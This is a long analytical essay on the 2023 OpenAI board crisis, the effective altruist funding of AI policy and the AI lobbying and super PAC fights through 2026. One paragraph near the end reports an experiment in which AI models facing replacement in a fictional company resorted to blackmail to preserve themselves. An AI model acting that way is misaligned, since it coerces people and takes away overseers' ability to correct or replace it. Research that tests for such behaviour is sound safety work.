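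This is strong evidence against the ideological reading, but it comes from an interested party. OpenAI released only the summary, and the committee that commissioned the review consisted of directors who had joined when Altman returned. In passages from a 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that many current and former employees were shocked at how little OpenAI disclosed, and that one board member thought questions about the review could create "a need for another investigation".

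Toner agreed with the review that trust was the problem. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board", as Fortune (2024) reported. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, she also said that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that executives had accused him of "psychological abuse".

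Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit testified to much of this under oath. Sutskever's memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. He stood by that description at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". In video testimony covered by Fortune (2026), Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight, with "no one single cause". Altman conceded that there had been "misunderstandings" but testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

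Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony should count as closer to one source than two. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever didn't check her claims with the colleagues she mentioned. Asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Toner's complaints about ChatGPT and the fund are separate, since they concern what the board itself was told. Sutskever also had a reason to go easy on OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in it and believed it was probably paying his lawyers.

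The verdict does not settle the matter, because the jury rejected Musk's claims as filed too late, without ruling on their merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The claims also concerned OpenAI's structure. Farrow and Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people, told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no smoking gun, only many small incidents that added up.

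### The best case for the ideological reading

The reason those incidents mattered so much lends some support to Schreckinger's reading. Many companies put up with a chief executive who tells people what they want to hear. But OpenAI's directors needed accurate information to oversee the development of a technology that some of them thought could end in catastrophe. Sutskever wrote that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", according to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes.

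Some of the alleged deceptions were about safety. The same passages describe an employee telling McCauley about a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had given people an early ChatGPT before finishing the safety review that OpenAI's rules required. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before the company's deployment safety board. This second example is less certain, because Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that process or what Altman had wanted.

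The directors' conduct after the firing is harder to explain without their beliefs about AI. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director of an ordinary company could hardly say this, but it makes sense for someone whose duty is to humanity and who thinks a reckless AI company might be worse than no company at all.

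That weekend the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic after disputes with Altman that were partly about safety. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. In a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that she hadn't arranged the call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

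The evidence best fits the view that the board fired Altman because it didn't trust him, and that trust mattered so much to its members partly because of their beliefs about AI. On this reading, ideology played a role, but a smaller one than Schreckinger gave it. The directors and Altman may have disagreed about how fast to go, but nobody has identified a decision about speed or safety on which they voted differently.

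### Two forecasts

Schreckinger suggested that the failed ouster might help the safety side win the argument, but inside OpenAI it at first weakened that side. The company dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that the team received between 1% and 2%.

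In the wider debate, the forecast was partly right. The obvious lesson of the crisis was that a company's own board could not be relied on to restrain it. Toner and McCauley drew that lesson in the Economist in May 2024, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". By the summer of 2026, outside controls had powerful supporters. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory safety testing, that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to create international tools for slowing development, and that Altman was trying to occupy both sides of the divide. It is hard to tell how much of this goes back to the failed ouster. AI systems had become far more capable in the meantime, which probably did more to change minds.

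He also predicted that Altman would meet less deference in Washington, and there were early signs of this. In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman with pointed questions about safety, including whether OpenAI would honour the 20% promise. But the White House grew more deferential. In January 2025 Altman stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. That May, two years after proposing licences, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be "disastrous". The Republican majority largely sided with him. In early 2026 OpenAI quickly made a deal with the Pentagon to replace Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its system for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

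Altman testified to senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him for not mentioning his indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice.

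## December 2023: the money behind AI policy

Schreckinger's colleague Brendan Bordelon wrote Politico's investigations into effective altruism's influence in Washington. He published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023 and an article on the RAND Corporation, a think tank, in mid-December. Schreckinger then interviewed him for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, published on 18 December.

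### What Bordelon found

The October article is about people as much as money. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government and think tanks, which federal law allows. By autumn 2023 Horizon fellows were in the offices of the three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies.

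Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that the new laws would affect. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which the foundation said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and that the programme valued ideological diversity. The programme probably attracted sympathetic applicants without requiring them to agree. Bordelon did not identify any provision that a fellow had written to suit a donor.

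Think tanks received much larger sums. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Helen Toner worked, got $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then oversaw technology policy in Biden's White House. In September 2023 he joined a trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND said he had no financial interest in the company.

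In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher who had worked in Biden's White House, wrote a proposal for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He told contacts that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the proposal wasn't final.

Bordelon's December article was about RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised it in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Bordelon reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which contained the reporting rule for powerful models. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial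 recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023.

Matching recommendations are weak evidence of authorship, since other people wanted similar rules. But according to Cruz, Matheny had openly said that RAND helped with the drafting, so the dispute is over how much it helped. Cruz's letter is less reliable on the money, calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" when it was Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is more careful, and warns against inferring from Matheny's ties to CSET that CSET's donors dictated his opinions.

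### Schreckinger's questions and Bordelon's answers

Schreckinger began by asking what the problem was, since think tanks are supposed to be close to governments and shape policy. Bordelon agreed that moving from the White House to RAND was not unusual. He was more concerned about the links between these officials and an ideological movement that was close to the leading AI companies. RAND, he said, was "just one piece of a broader machine" that effective altruists were building in Washington.

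Some RAND employees also raised concerns about its AI work at a meeting, and Bordelon obtained a recording. Schreckinger wrote that some employees feared RAND had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. Neither reporter said how many employees felt this way or whether any had seen a funder change a finding.

Schreckinger then asked Bordelon what the issue was if, as RAND said, its funders did not influence its recommendations. Bordelon answered that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the subject it wanted studied, but gave so much money that policy experts hesitated to criticise its priorities on the record. He called this a "chilling effect" and said think tanks "across the board" had ended up saying the same thing about existential risk.

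This is the best argument in the interview. A foundation that chooses which questions researchers study can change a debate without changing any of their conclusions, and RAND's rules against interference would not prevent that. The argument is also hard to check, because the witnesses won't speak publicly. The two main critics Bordelon quoted by name in October, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, both worked at universities, which is consistent with his claim that people at think tanks were more reluctant to speak publicly.

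But "across the board" is an overstatement. Levine had told Bordelon that many of the foundation's grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe, and CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. In January 2024 RAND also published a result that weakened the case for alarm, from an experiment in which teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a chatbot's help than with the internet alone.

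Schreckinger's third question was whether the movement's efforts were really altruistic or "just a fresh new guise for typical industry lobbying efforts". Bordelon said the two weren't mutually exclusive. He said even critics thought most effective altruists were "true believers" about existential risk, but that one easy explanation for the money was that people at the top AI companies wanted a "deliberate distraction" from rules on privacy, bias and copyright. These explanations are hard to reconcile unless the believers and the people at the companies are different groups who want the same policies for different reasons.

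Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz told Bordelon that any returns on the investment would go back into philanthropy. Levine said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no equity.

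They also disagreed about who would gain from strict rules. Raji argued that only a few large companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench them. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers, whose systems were less dangerous. Both effects are possible, since a licence can cost OpenAI money and still keep out a future rival. But some leaders of these companies came out against licensing, which suggests it was not simply a scheme to help them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", and Altman had turned against it by 2025.

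Effective altruists complained that Politico held them to a harsher standard than ordinary lobbyists. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that Bordelon's later article on industry lobbying, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, treated companies' efforts as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious". Fortune (2023) had responded to his October article by comparing the network with corporate lobbying, on which Apple had raised its spending by 44% and Intel by 72% since 2021.

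Schreckinger's introduction partly justifies the complaint, because it said that "much" of the money shaping the AI debate came from backers of effective altruism but gave no figure for what companies spent. The fellowships were still worth investigating. Companies have to register their lobbyists and report what they pay them, while few people outside Congress would know that a foundation was funding a Senate aide's salary.

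When asked about other factions, Bordelon named the effective accelerationists. He did not know how much money they had, but he heard similar views from Andreessen Horowitz and other venture capital firms. Schreckinger asked whether this was just "another group of wealthy tech investors" who wanted less regulation. Bordelon turned instead to researchers who think AI will be neither a catastrophe nor a miracle, and will develop in fits and starts like any other technology. He said their argument was "not getting a lot of money or attention".

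The accelerationists' money was more visible than Bordelon suggested. Three days earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted Ben Horowitz announcing that Andreessen Horowitz would start donating to political candidates based on a single issue, technology.

Schreckinger ended by joking about the comparison some people made between effective altruism and a cult. He asked whether effective altruists were more likely to be performing rites from the film *Eyes Wide Shut* or messaging Eliezer Yudkowsky about thought experiments. "Obviously the latter," said Bordelon. Two years later, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, defended the movement to the Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2025). He told her, in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that a movement that saves 50,000 lives a year "would be some cult".

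### The claim that evidence was lacking

Bordelon told Schreckinger that there was "just not enough evidence at the moment" for some of the fears about the most advanced AI. This was a fair description of late 2023, when warnings of catastrophe rested mainly on arguments about systems that did not exist yet. But the lack of evidence was less reassuring than it sounded, because a government that waits for proof that a future system is dangerous may not get it until the system does damage.

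Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had once said that AI "freaked" him out, told Bordelon in 2024 that fear alone was not enough reason to legislate, and that he wanted to know which specific danger a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the House's AI task force with Lieu, said that AI's negative effects did not include "an army of evil robots".

There is now strong evidence of at least one serious danger from AI, hacking. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that an attacker with little skill could use them to launch extensive cyberattacks. Both companies withheld the models from general release. Kevin Frazier is a fellow at the Cato and Abundance institutes, which usually favour light regulation, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

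The evidence that AI systems might escape human control is weaker, but it now includes experiments. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them, and many tried blackmail. Researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Human extinction remains a forecast. Some of the people Bordelon described as lacking evidence have since been proved right about misuse, but the rest of their case is unresolved.

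The new models also changed minds in Washington. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by May 2026 a new frontier model had led the administration to reconsider its position. That June, Obernolte joined the Democrat Lori Trahan on an AI bill.

### From fellowships to super PACs

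General searches turn up no piece on AI by Schreckinger after the December interview, though they may miss work in Politico's own archive. His colleagues continued to report on the money behind AI policy.

Derek Robertson interviewed Brian Chau, the director of the Alliance for the Future, shortly after it launched in early 2024. The alliance was a nonprofit that lobbied for unrestricted open-source AI development. Its board included Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind "Based Beff Jezos", but Chau was wary of calling it accelerationist. He said effective accelerationists had "positions on the meaning of life", whereas he was a practical person. He would accept new laws against misusing AI if the laws hardly affected ordinary users.

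Robertson asked whether AI would get super PACs, as crypto had. Chau expected AI to have a much broader political coalition than crypto, because people could see AI's benefits in their own lives.

Larger interests soon overtook the alliance. In his 2024 article, Bordelon described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, helped by the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict safety rules would let China take America's lead in AI. UnHerd (2025) judged that the accelerationists had more power over the White House's AI policy than anyone else after Trump returned to office. It counted national security hawks as a separate faction with a clearer view of the technology.

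In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed a network of super PACs called Leading the Future, which started with $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI laws and another $65 million into two more, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Companies also spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

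Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND look small beside these sums. The comparison is rough, since research grants and campaign advertisements serve different purposes, and a few well-placed experts may matter more than many advertisements. But by 2026, Schreckinger's suggestion that effective altruists supplied much of the money in AI policy no longer described the funding well.

The side that wanted regulation also had corporate money by then. In *Capitol Hill Climbing*, Hillier names Anthropic as a major donor to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, 2026).

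It is hard to tell how much the spending achieved. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator responsible for the state's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress. Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* in April 2026 that the attacks were backfiring by raising Bores's profile and bringing him donations. Bores then lost his primary. The network had backed 28 candidates, and 25 of them won their primaries, but groups that want to look powerful often support candidates who were going to win anyway.

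### David Sacks and "propaganda money"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, took the argument about effective altruist money much further than Bordelon had, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt for the figure. Weiss-Blatt, a researcher, has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their funding to a few donors. Those donors include Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, one of the crypto theorists Schreckinger had recommended watching in January 2023.

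Sacks called the funding "propaganda money". As evidence that it had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology that the government promotes. Adelstein made a better objection to Roytburg, arguing that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. If the donors had swayed public opinion, more people would presumably fear extinction.

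Open Philanthropy replied that AI could bring enormous benefits but also posed "some unprecedented risks". It said it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. Adelstein added that a warning shouldn't be dismissed because wealthy people agree with it.

Sacks's charge also partly conflicts with the one critics made in 2023. Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of catastrophe would protect the leading AI companies, while Sacks thought it was hurting the industry. The same donations could help Anthropic and harm Meta, but anyone making either charge needs to say which companies they mean.

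### The leaders of AI companies change sides

By 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from the companies themselves. In June Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In September Dario Amodei asked leading companies to slow down where necessary, admit independent evaluators and agree on common safety standards. Altman broadly endorsed this, Nolan (2026) reported in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*.

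Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new rules. Zuckerberg argued that the market would punish unsafe companies because nobody wants an AI agent that misbehaves, and because companies are liable for the harm they cause. These incentives work best for harms that customers notice and courts can award damages for. They would not help much with a catastrophe that ruined the company along with everybody else, or with an attack on people who had never bought the product.

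Sacks stuck to his view that the alarm was a political tactic. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Some still worried that safety rules would protect large companies. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, warned that letting a few dominant firms coordinate on safety could create "a cartel by any other name". But its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Nolan that "we absolutely need regulation", so long as the companies building the most advanced systems did not write it alone. Raji had made a similar point about licensing in 2023, but Cohere, as a competitor, had its own interest in the outcome.

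### Whether two camps still describe the contest

Frazier thinks the division between accelerationists and "doomers" was always a false choice, since a person can want AI to spread quickly and still want tests before companies release a powerful hacking tool. Trump's record partly supports this view. Fortune (2026) reported that his advisers were close to adopting many Biden-era AI policies in May 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks, who had left his post, and Zuckerberg then helped talk Trump out of signing an executive order. In June Trump signed one that set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models. By September he was dismissing AI concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026) in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*. He also dropped a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind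 for an industry-funded oversight body.

With these reversals, the president seems to have been responding to different visitors more than siding with either camp. His supporters were also divided, and Kahn found that much of the MAGA movement favoured regulating AI. OpenAI does not clearly belong to either camp, since its president had funded a network against regulation while its chief executive was endorsing a slowdown.

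The two-camp picture still describes the rival super PACs fairly well, but it leaves out most voters. Leicht argued in April that a populist backlash was growing on both left and right, and that accelerationists and safety advocates were both losing to it. The November midterms partly supported this. According to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), Democrats appealed to scepticism about AI and won control of both chambers of Congress. Other issues must have contributed to the result, but Chau's broad coalition in favour of AI had not appeared.

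The winners had their own ties to AI money. A staffer for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had built a program with Anthropic's Claude that read colleagues' posts and drafted political advice. Mesa relays a report that one of the program's memos, written after the Anthropic researcher resigned, recommended hearings on AI "rather than a bill". The memo also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he had not known about the program and never used its material.
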